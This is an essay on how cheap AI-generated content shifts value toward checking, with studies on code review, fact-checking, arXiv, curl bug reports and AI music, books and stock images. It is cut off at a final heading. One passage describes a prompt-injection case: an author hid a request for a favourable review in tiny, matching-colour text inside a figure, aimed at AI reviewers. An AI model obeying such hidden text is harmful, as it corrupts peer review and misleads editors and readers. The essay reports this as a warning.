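Passing tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, so most teams also have a colleague read each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it. In 2025 Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and that the average request was 154% larger. Review time rose 91% and bugs rose 9%. Since the average request grew more than review time did, reviewers may have spent about a quarter less time on each line.

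The 2026 figures look worse. Faros tracked 22,000 developers and found that as teams went from low to high AI use, the rate of merging rose 16.2% while production incidents per pull request more than tripled. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports from the same data that the median review took more than five times as long.

These numbers need some care, because Faros sells tools for tracking the problem it describes, and teams that adopt AI quickly may be changing in other ways too. The numbers are also better evidence of a queue than of how much work checking takes, since review time can include waiting. A pull request that waits two days for a ten-minute review still takes only ten minutes of labour.

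*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, looked at public code on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, and found that the median pull request from an AI agent was merged faster than the median human one in every month studied. Some of this speed came from merging without review. In May 2025, 34% of the projects that merged AI agents' pull requests had reviewed none of them, though the share fell to 13% by February 2026. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) also finds faster merging on GitHub, but the pull requests of four of the five agents it covers drew more comments than human ones. The exception, OpenAI's Codex, may get easier tasks.

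The two sets of results could both be true. Faros measured all the work of teams that use AI heavily, whereas the GitHub studies compared AI pull requests with human ones. A single AI pull request could pass review quickly while the growing backlog slows the team's work overall.

AI reviewers are taking over some of this reading, but their comments need checking as well. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) covers about 180,000 suggestions from the company's own AI reviewer. Developers implemented only a third of them. The share rose from 25% to 48% in eight months, which suggests that the tool is improving or that developers are becoming more willing to accept its suggestions. The report also counts 1.6 times as many review findings per pull request for AI as for people, which doesn't fully support its claim that AI writes 1.6 times as many bugs.

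### Eighty-two photographs

Fact-checkers have no equivalent of Lean, but AI has made their work cheaper too. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026), a researcher who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers describes running his newest one on 82 photos from the social network X. It ran overnight without supervision and was finishing the next morning.

One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition didn't come out until June 2005. It also found an interview in which Gomez said they first met around 2009. Caulfield thinks even an experienced fact-checker would have struggled to spot the Xbox clue.

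Many of the other checks relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar photos. A published fact-check, unlike a private reading of a paper, can save the next person the work. The agent's cost is therefore low partly because people had already done some of the checking.

Caulfield says the results still need human validation. He evaluated his own tool, and he gives neither an error rate nor a cost. If an editon on $30 an hour needed three minutes to check each result, the 82 photos would take about four hours. That is $1.50 per photo, roughly eight times the cost per article of Huang and colleagues' agent. When the automated work costs this little, human validation makes up most of the total. If people can't get any faster, as MIT Sloan assumes, the editor can save money only by validating fewer results. Caulfield expects every fact-checker to be supervising a mostly automated process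 by mid-2027.

### When AI can check AI

The cheap checks described so far rely on something outside the AI model, such as Lean, a test suite or a 2005 press release. An AI that judges another AI's work just by reading it has no such outside reference, and adding a second AI reader may not help.

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses a tenth of the faults that got past the first, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10%. If the second misses half of the faults that got past the first, together they miss 5%.

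For the $1,000 report with a one-in-ten chance of being faulty, adding the independent checker is worth about $10. The checker with identical blind spots costs just as much and its approval looks just as reassuring, but adding it is worth nothing.

Catalini and colleagues warned about shared blind spots but did not estimate how common they are. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match about 33% of the time.

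Models from the same company tended to share errors. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Catalini and colleagues' advice to use a checker of a different lineage may therefore help less as models improve. A buyer can't use the 60% figure directly in the example above. They would need to know how often the second checker misses a fault that the first has missed, which probably varies with the kind of fault.

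Cheap generation can make an AI judge less reliable, because the more programs the judge chooses from, the more likely its favourite is one it overrates. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this with very small programs. When they chose the best of 2,048 candidates by running them, the winner matched 83% of the test cases on average, up from 8% for a single candidate. When a simple trained judge chose by looking at the code, the match rate peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 10% by 2,048.

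Real language models used as judges showed a milder version of this problem. The weaker judge became less reliable as it chose from more candidates, while a stronger one stayed much more reliable. These are small experiments, but they suggest that a judge's error rate on ordinary work understates the risk when it has to pick from a very large number of candidates.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) reach a related conclusion by theory alone in *NOVA*. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 candidate discoveries, 500 of them wrong, and its checker passes 1% of the wrong ones. The five errors that get through hardly matter if the batch also contains 200 new and true results. Once the AI has used up the easy discoveries, a batch might contain only three new and true results. Most of the newly accepted results are then wrong, even though the checker is no worse.

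Authors can also try to fool an AI reader. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes an author who hid an instruction in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, asking for a "balanced but ultimately good review". A second AI reviewer might well follow the instruction too, but it would have no effect on the proof checker Lean.

Even a quick, reliable check is useful only if someone runs it. Looking up whether a cited paper exists takes a few seconds, and software can do it. Yet an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

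## How people choose what to read when they cannot check it all

Someone with more papers than they can check can leave a paper unread or believe it because of who wrote it. Both options take little effort, and neither earns a checker any money. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) presents a small economic model of this choice. The model is about research papers, but the reasoning would fit most things that people read and can't fully check.

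### Ignore, check or trust

Every author in the model has a reputation ρ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. A reader who uses a correct paper gains V, and one who uses a wrong paper loses D. The reader can do one of three things with each paper:

- ignore it, which is worth 0
- trust it, which is worth ρV − (1 − ρ)D on average
- check it and use it only if it is correct, which is worth ρV − c_v

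A check takes κ units of attention, and all readers together have A units. Here c_v is the value those κ units would have had if used on another paper.

Checking is better than ignoring when the expected gain, ρV, exceeds c_v, or equivalently when ρ > c_v/V. It is better than trusting when the expected damage, (1 − ρ)D, exceeds c_v, or equivalently when ρ < 1 − c_v/D. Readers therefore ignore authors whose ρ is below c_v/V, trust those whose ρ is above 1 − c_v/D, and check those in between.

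Authors benefit a little from every paper, even an unread one, because it lengthens their publication list. They benefit more if readers use it. When the cost of writing, c_w, falls, they write more papers, which compete for the same attention. This raises the cost of checking, c_v, and the band narrows from both sides until the two cutoffs meet at D/(V + D).

In Kuhle's example, reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1, D is 2, and both of the author's benefits are 1. With these values, the result depends only on A × c_w / κ.

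| A × c_w / κ | Cost of a check | Readers ignore | Readers check | Readers trust | Share of papers they check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 0 | nobody | everybody | nobody | 100% |
| 0.87 | 0.30 | below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.85 | above 0.85 | 59% |
| 0.17 | 0.60 | below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 | above 0.70 | 12% |
| close to 0 | close to 0.67 | below 0.67 | almost nobody | above 0.67 | close to 0% |

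Between the second row and the third, the cost of writing falls by about four fifths if nothing else changes. Authors write nearly five times as many papers, but readers check the same number as before.

In the second row, readers check papers from both a newcomer who is right half the time and a professor who is right 80% of the time. In the third, they ignore all the newcomer's papers, though half are correct, and trust all the professor's, though a fifth are wrong. Once writing is free, readers decide only by whether an author's reputation is above two thirds. One in six of the papers they then trust is wrong, and one in three of those they ignore is correct.

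### Why the name can be worth more than the check

The model partly supports the claim that checking becomes the valuable input. Between the two middle rows, attention gets scarcer and the value of a check doubles from 0.30 to 0.60. But that value can't go above VD/(V + D), or 0.67 here, because at that point readers stop checking and go by the author's name. A professional checker could charge up to 0.67 for vetting an author right at the threshold. The check is worth only 0.10 for an author whose papers are right 95% of the time, or for one whose papers are right 10% of the time.

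Authors above the threshold face no such ceiling, since readers use everything they write. In Kuhle's example, they write twice as many papers as the authors whom readers ignore and get four times the net benefit. Each further fall in the cost of writing increases that advantage in absolute terms, while the number of checks does not change. The gains from cheap writing can therefore go to established authors instead of checkers.

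Kuhle says this pattern matches a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, in which an author's name swayed even referees who had agreed to review the paper. The referees received the same paper with different author lines. When it named only its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it named no one and 65% when it named only the junior co-author.

Two of the model's simplifications matter. The first is that reputations are fixed, and Kuhle suggests they might come from work published before the flood of AI content. But a reputation is mostly a record of past checks. If readers stop checking, a professor who gets careless can stay trusted for years, and a careful newcomer has no way to build a reputation. The second is that using a trusted paper takes no attention. Nobody can read everything by every reputable author, so the real threshold might be higher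 and the group of winners smaller.

The band can also widen, if κ, the attention a check takes, falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. In Kuhle's example, which starts at 0.75 on the table's scale, readers check every paper by the time the cost of writing has halved and a check takes a quarter of the attention. Mathematicians who can get a proof into Lean may already be in this position for correctness.

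Adding checkers would help as much as improving their tools, because doubling the total time available for checking (A) has the same effect as halving the time each check takes (κ). To make up for a four-fifths fall in the cost of writing, a field would need about five times as much checking time, and Kuhle's model includes no one who would pay for it.

### Asking an AI for the consensus

Readers might cope with the volume of writing by asking an AI to summarise a whole literature. Kuhle treats such a summary as a vote in which the majority answer wins.

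Suppose 100 papers address a yes-or-no question, and readers rely on an AI summary that reports the majority answer. Careful researchers get it right 80% of the time, independently of each other, but every paper written with AI repeats the same mistake. If 30 of the papers are AI-written, 56 of the 70 careful ones are right, and the summary is correct. If 40 are AI-written, only 48 of the 100 papers are right, and the summary gives every reader the same wrong answer.

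If careful papers are right with probability q, the tipping point is an AI-written share of 1 − 1/(2q), which is 37.5% in this example. The AI-written share rises as writing gets cheaper, because copying the AI's answer costs almost nothing while independent work costs as much as before.

Assuming that AI-written papers all agree is pessimistic, even though models share many errors. If each paper contained the AI's answer only half the time and was otherwise based on independent work, the tipping point would move to 75%.

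AI referees can make a summary of accepted papers wrong even when nobody used AI to write them. Suppose there are 100 careful papers, of which 80 are correct and 20 agree with an AI that is wrong. If an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but only one in five of the others, it accepts 20 wrong papers and 16 correct ones. The wrong papers now outnumber the correct ones, so the summary is wrong. Kuhle's remedy is to let the summary draw on preprints, which authors post before any referee has seen them.

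### When the cover letter stopped meaning much

Kuhle assumes that readers know nothing about a paper except who wrote it. Real readers could also see how much effort had gone into it, which used to be a fair guide to quality. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, describes a study of this by Kusumegi and colleagues. It found that more complex prose goes with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers since 2023.

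Hiring provides better data because researchers can see what readers would give up for a sign of effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 fixed-price jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released near the middle of that period, in November 2022. In April 2023, the platform also gave some paying members an AI tool that writes a proposal in one click.

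To measure the signal in a proposal, Galdin and Silbert had a language model read it alongside the job post and score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands how complex the task is. The other four cover general matters such as grammar and relevant experience. The five specific scores count double, but they drop to zero if more than 96% of the text matches another proposal by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

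Before ChatGPT, proposals scored 5.2 on average. Proposals that workers spent longer on scored higher, even among those by the same worker, and a high score predicted that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only about a minute and a half between opening the job post and applying. Proposals from the platform's AI tool averaged 11.9, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower. By 2024, the score no longer predicted who would do the job well. Time spent on the application still did, but employers can't see it.

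Galdin and Silbert then worked out how much employers cared about the proposal and about the reputation score that the platform calculates. They express each as the price cut that would help an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A more tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| A better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

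This looks a lot like Kuhle's prediction. The average job drew 63 applications instead of 29. Employers looked at about 17 of them instead of 12, a smaller share, and relied more on reputation. The page layout may explain part of this shift, because the platform lists applicants largely by reputation. An employer who starts at the top and gets tired will appear to value reputation more when the list is longer.

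Reputation was a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could observe about a worker, apart from the proposal and the price, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

A simulation of the labor market before ChatGPT isolates the effect of losing written proposals as a signal. Without them, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, and wages fall by 5%. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers have to compare workers mostly on price.

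These are simulated figures for an extreme case, since real proposals kept more than half of their value to employers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform and found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because even in the simulation the share of jobs filled drops by only 1.5%, and the main change is in who gets them. Cui and colleagues also warn that other labour markets may have fewer credible signals to fall back on.

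The simulation suggests that employers have little reason to pay for checks on freelancers. As a group, employers come out slightly ahead, by less than 1%, because lower wages make up for weaker workers, while able freelancers lose. An individual employer still values a one-standard-deviation difference in ability at about $52, but the average winning bid is around $110, which leaves little money for an interview or a skills test.

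### curl and the bug reports

An employer can rely on good ratings when hiring, but the maintainers of important software can't treat security warnings that way. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, offering money to anyone who reported a real security hole. Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the scheme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid their finders over $100,000.

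In the earlier years more than 15% of the reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 fewer than 5% did.

Bad reports were already common in 2024, when Stenberg found that 65% of reports weren't even bugs. He could usually dismiss these within minutes because they looked bad, but he was already worried about bad reports that looked good: "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets." AI then made every report long and good-looking.

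By his account, three or four members of a seven-person security team each spend between half an hour and three hours on a report. At the low end, if three people spend half an hour each, the team spends 10 person-hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are valid and 30 when 5% are. The finder of a real vulnerability received $1,220 on average. The project got a cut of each bounty from the sponsor, so it earned nothing for the time it spent on invalid reports.

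Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports. He thinks money was a big part of the problem, but it can't be the only cause, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly.

At first, reports all but stopped. In March the project returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left when the bounty ended, but still offered no money. Reports then surged again, and this time they were good. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the confirmed share back at 15 to 16%, with the volume doubled. In his May post *The pressure*, Stenberg reports more than one submission a day, twice the 2025 rate. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, he mentions 18 within 24 hours, as many as the project used to get in two months.

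AI tools had improved, and by the autumn every report involved AI to some extent, so ending the bounty probably doesn't explain the better quality. In Kuhle's terms, the better reports moved unknown reporters from the group a reader can safely ignore to the group a reader has to check. This made curl safer, but it also made its maintainers' lives worse, because they have to fix a real vulnerability and publish an advisory as well as assess the report.

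The project has rationed its attention since then. It took no vulnerability reports in July, and since 26 October it has asked people to post low- and medium-severity problems in public, where anyone can help assess them. The team has also raised the bar for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that after the project signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four, one of which recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But the project can't easily ignore the scanner's emails, because in September the scanner led to the discovery of one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years.

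### Fees, identity checks and invitations

Stenberg had tried milder measures before he dropped the bounty. According to LWN's report on a talk he gave, he first added a question about AI use to the submission form. Three or four reporters answered honestly before the admissions stopped. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped a little.

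People kept suggesting an entry fee, perhaps refunded for valid reports. This would be a classic costly signal. If the bounty still paid $1,220, someone whose reports are right 5% of the time would expect to win $61 per report, so a deposit of about $65 would make them lose money on average. Someone who is right half the time would expect to win $610 per report, so the deposit would matter little to them.

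Unlike the other measures, a fee also raises money that could go to the people who do the checking, but it raises much only if bad reports keep coming. If the $65 deposit deters bad reports, the maintainers save time but collect little. A fee does little to deter people who are confident but wrong. Stenberg thought many of the people sending him nonsense sincerely believed they were helping, and they would have expected their money back. He turned the idea down because international payments and refunds are a nuisance and because a fee would put off some people with real findings.

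An invitation list costs nothing to join and would be easy to run, but it might exclude people who find real vulnerabilities. curl's records show that the project had paid 69 bounties to 27 people by late 2024. The five most successful received 44 of them, including 25 that went to Harry Sintonen. A list limited to those five, even if chosen in hindsight, would have excluded the people who found the remaining 25 vulnerabilities, more than a third of the total.

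The preprint server arXiv, which hosts nearly three million research papers, has tried most of the remaining ways to screen content. Volunteers moderate what it posts. Until this January, first-time authors also had to pass a light identity check, which required only an email address from a reputable institution. According to Library Learning Space (2026), newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, because fraudulent submissions had been rising. This works like an invitation, so it is easier for people who already know someone in the field.

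In October 2025, arXiv announced the rule that drew the most attention in a blog notice, *Attention Authors* (2025). Its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. arXiv, as quoted by HKUST Library, blamed generative AI for making papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results.

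Under this rule, the referees of journals and conferences check the paper. They are mostly unpaid, and arXiv contributes nothing toward the work. Kuhle objects that the rule also brings the biases of peer review into the one place that was free of them. This objection is weaker for review articles than for new results, because a review mostly repeats what other papers found, so leaving it out removes little independent evidence. If AI wrote many of the rejected reviews, a summary of what remains could be more accurate by Kuhle's formula.

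arXiv's newest measure is a cap. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the server received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October each person may submit two papers a month, and rejected ones count. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) complains that the server has set the pace of science by how much time its volunteers have, which is roughly true. The cap didn't lighten their load in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counts 42,000 new papers in October, or about 1,350 a day, the same daily rate as in September.

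| Response | Who checks what gets through | Does it pay them? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee (curl decided against it) | the project's maintainers | it could, while bad reports keep coming |
| Identity check (arXiv until January 2026) | volunteer moderators | no |
| Endorsement (arXiv since January 2026) | volunteer moderators | no |
| Peer review first (arXiv computer science since October 2025) | referees elsewhere, then moderators | arXiv doesn't |
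| Cap on submissions (arXiv since October 2026) | volunteer moderators | no |
| Public handling of minor reports (curl since October 2026) | maintainers and anyone who volunteers | no |

Identity checks, endorsements and caps protect the existing checkers' time by keeping people out or slowing them down, but they don't increase the total time available for checking.

curl does have a way to buy more. Companies can pay for a support contract, and this money already lets a few of the developers work on the project full time. In May, Stenberg asked more firms to sign up so that he could hire others to share the load. During the break in July, only paying customers could count on help, and he thought that this might persuade some worried companies to become customers. Not one did. A company that doesn't pay gets the same fixes as one that does.

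## Marketplaces flooded with AI-made goods

curl and arXiv give their products away, so each extra submission costs them time and brings in no money. A marketplace can pay for checking out of its sales. Amazon, Spotify and the sites that sell stock photographs keep a share of what buyers spend, and in return they rank the goods, hide some of them and remove the worst. Buyers rarely see this work. Someone who finds a decent detective novel on the first page of results has no idea what is on page 40.

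If value moves to checking, marketplaces should benefit. But a marketplace also earns money on whatever sells, so it may make more by selling large numbers of AI-made goods than by limiting them.

### Music that almost nobody plays

The French streaming service Deezer has run its own detector for fully AI-generated music since the start of 2025 and publishes the results every few months.

| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Share of those streams that are fraudulent |
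|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – | – |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | up to 85% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | up to 85% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% (2025 figure) |

ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* report most of the earlier numbers. The latest numbers come from a Deezer press release by Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer now licenses its detector to other companies, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem.

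The number of uploads that Deezer doesn't flag as AI-generated has hardly changed. It works out to about 90,000 a day in January 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026. So far, AI music has added to human music without replacing it.

Fraudulent streams are fake plays, usually by bots, made to collect royalties. If the 85% figure is right, real people playing AI tracks account for less than half a percent of all streams. This is an imperfect measure of demand because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. According to Michigan Public (2025), it did this to find out how many people would play them unprompted.

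AI music isn't the main source of fake plays either. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all streams on Deezer are fraudulent. AI tracks can account for at most 2.6 of those eight percentage points, so removing every AI track would still leave most of the fraud.

Listeners are poor judges of whether their music is AI-generated. In a survey of 9,000 people (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among 53,000 people who moved to Deezer in October, 57% had at least one such track in the library they brought with them. These are two different groups, and one track in a library of thousands is not much. Eighty percent of survey respondents want labels on AI music, and 41% of streaming users would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to give all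 its users this filter before the end of the year, rather than sell it as an extra.

Since July, Deezer has also been deleting AI tracks promoted with fake plays and those that nobody has played for six months, according to PCW Plus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

Spotify, the largest streaming service, said in September 2025 that it had removed over 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months. Its catalogue then held a little over 100 million tracks. It also announced a filter to stop its software from recommending spammers' tracks, and stricter rules against AI imitations of singers' voices. Since 2024 it has paid royalties on a recording only if people streamed it at least 1,000 times in the previous year, and it charges labels and distributors a penalty for tracks with blatantly fake plays.

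### Who loses from a fake play

Streaming services generally set aside part of their revenue for rights holders and divide it according to each track's share of the streams. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that this pool is finite, so money that goes to fraudsters comes out of everyone else's share.

Suppose the pool is $1 million a month, real listeners play 100 million tracks, and bots add 2 million plays of AI tracks. That proportion is roughly consistent with Deezer's figures.

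| | Without bots | With bots |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | 100 million | 102 million |
| Payment per stream | 1 cent | 0.98 cents |
| A label with 30 million streams | $300,000 | $294,118 |
| A musician with 10,000 streams | $100 | $98.04 |
| The bots' owners | $0 | $19,608 |

The label would pay up to $5,882 a month for a filter that caught every fake play. The musician would pay up to $1.96, which is too little to fund much filtering. The service keeps the same share of its subscribers' money in both columns, so it gains nothing directly by filtering. But it needs the big labels' catalogues, and the labels can make filtering a condition of supplying them. Thousands of musicians who each lose a little could not organise to get the same check.

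Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum makes the fraud harder. Someone who spreads the 2 million plays over 4,000 tracks, at 500 each, now earns nothing. To be paid for all the plays, they would have to use 2,000 tracks or fewer, and the heavier fake traffic on each track would be easier to spot. An obscure human musician with 900 real plays also loses $9 under this rule.

The arithmetic is the same if the 2 million plays are genuine and are in addition to the others. Labels therefore gain from keeping out even AI music that people enjoy, while listeners benefit only if they didn't want the excluded music. The law firm Venable (2026) blames the way abundance changes incentives, but a pooled royalty also gives established rights holders an incentive to call all new competition spam. Deezer withholds royalties for fake plays but has so far been cautious about withholding them for real plays of AI tracks.

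### Three times as many books

Amazon sells over two thirds of the world's ebooks, and anyone can publish one there at almost no cost. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language ebooks. Releases rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to over 300,000 in late 2025. According to FlowingData, Amazon said its internal metrics did not show that much growth but wouldn't share them.

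Reimers and Waldfogel measured the quality of about 331,000 randomly sampled books from 2020 to 2025 by counting how many customers had rated each one, adjusting for how long it had been on sale. They then ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of these books through an AI detector. The share flagged as AI-written was near zero until 2022 and passed 60% during 2025.

Books made with AI get about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books in the same category and month, and their average star rating is also lower. Most of the gap arises because newcomers and less successful authors use AI more, but an author's AI books also do worse than the same author's other books.

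The average new book has therefore become less popular, but readers can still have more good books to choose from. If the share of new books worth reading falls from 10% to 5% while the number published rises from 1,000 to 3,000, readers have 150 good books instead of 100. Reimers and Waldfogel find roughly this pattern. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month are no better than before, but the books ranked below them are better than those that used to hold the same ranks.

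Reimers and Waldfogel estimate how much AI books add to consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. A reader who would pay $8 for a $5 novel gets $3 of surplus. Compared with a market that had only the human-written new releases, they estimate that AI books added 0.4% to consumer surplus in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers are assumed to swap one book for another. In the January version of the paper, they had expected a much larger long-run gain of 25% to 50%.

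The calculation could not have found a loss. In its simplest form, consumer surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^δ)

where δ measures how much buyers like a book and the sum runs over all the books on sale. Every book adds something to the sum, however bad it is, because the formula has no term for the time readers spend looking. The version behind the 7.2% has the same property. The data determine how big the gain is, but its direction comes from the model. *The Impact of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (2024), a theoretical paper, does allow for information overload, but its formula makes consumers worse off when quality gets too high, which seems to be the wrong variable.

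Authors may be worse off even if readers aren't. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched 14,419 self-published genre novels to daily Amazon sales. They ran the full text of each book through an AI detector and classed those with over 25% AI text as substantially AI-generated. These made up 20% of the books and 11% of the revenue. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful one brought in $643,000 in a year.

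The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. These headline figures exaggerate the change because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and so starts from almost nothing. The better comparison counts each book's pre-orders and sales in its first 90 days. On this measure, novels without any AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where such novels earned 35% more and where AI arrived last and spread least. This fits the idea that AI books take sales from human ones, though genres differ in many other ways.

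Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who were publishing before ChatGPT now release more books than before, and take this as a sign that AI hasn't displaced those authors. Both results can hold if authors write more and earn less per book. An AI novel could also push a human-written one out of the top 25 without making the top 25 any better or worse to read.

Human authors' lead over AI books is smaller in genres where more titles are in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Kindle Unlimited pays authors from a shared pool, so AI books dilute human authors' earnings much as AI tracks dilute musicians'. But self-published novelists are scattered, so they can't threaten to withdraw a third of the catalogue. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content to it but doesn't tell buyers. It also limits authors to three new books a day, or over 1,000 a year.

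### A stock-image site that reviews every upload

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a marketplace that does more checking. It sells stock images to businesses and journalists, and its staff review every submission for technical quality and originality. In December 2022 it began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, it kept AI images out of some markets, such as images with brand names.

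The ban gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They measured how much each outcome changed in the markets that allowed AI and subtracted the change in the markets that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in demand for images. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives updated estimates:

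| | Change after the site allowed AI images |
|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% |
| Images produced without AI | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% |
| Active artists who don't use AI | −29% |
| Total sales | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −28% |
| Image quality | +10% |

In the 2025 version, total sales rose by only 39%, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but their direction is the same in both versions. Buyers got more and better images, and artists who don't use AI lost business. The average quality of those artists' images rose by 2%, which suggests that the weaker artists left. Kim, Jin and Lee's related study of a Japanese art site, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators posted less after an image generator launched. Comic artists, who need a consistent style from one panel to the next, were less affected.

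The stock-image site keeps 67% of the net price and pays the artist 33%. Suppose it used to sell 100 images a month at $1 each, all made without AI. With the new estimates it sells 182, of which 72 are made without AI. Its own income goes from $67 to $122. Artists who don't use AI go from $33 to $24, and the sellers of AI images get $36. (Buyers pay by subscription, so extra downloads don't all bring in extra money, and the site's gain is probably smaller.)

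Checking helps make AI images saleable, but the income goes first to the marketplace's owner. The owner must pay reviewers out of its share and hires them at whatever wage they will accept. The site also develops its own AI image tools, which gives it another reason to accept AI images.

Goldberg and Lam suggest that labels and legal rules help AI and non-AI images coexist. They can't test the effect of labels separately, because every AI image had to have one. Their result is encouraging for sites where people review AI images, but it may not apply to sites without human review.

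### When the ratings are for sale

Amazon ranks products partly by earlier customers' purchases and reviews, and sellers can pay for both. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) followed around 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product and leaves a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price.

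Buying fake reviews raised products' ratings and review counts for a short time. Researchers studied a period when Amazon briefly deleted far more reviews than usual and concluded that the fake reviews had increased sales substantially. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the products were poor and that real customers had noticed. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but it took over 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had made their sales.

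AI makes the text of a review free, but the text was never the main cost of a paid review on Amazon. Suppose a seller pays for a review by refunding the reviewer's purchase of a $20 product. The product costs $8 to make and deliver, and Amazon charges a $3 commission. The seller receives $17 from Amazon and refunds $20, so the review costs $11 including the product. AI removes most of the cost on sites that accept reviews from people who haven't bought anything, because there the cost was mostly the writing.

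Amazon also earns its $3 on the sham purchase. Still, it says it blocked over 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, though that figure doesn't show how many got through. A US Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, with fines of over $50,000 per violation.

Customers who write reviews do some of the work of detecting AI-made goods. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews in which readers of technical and trade non-fiction say they suspect AI wrote the book. These warnings help later customers, but the reviewers have usually already paid for the book.

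### What a commission rewards

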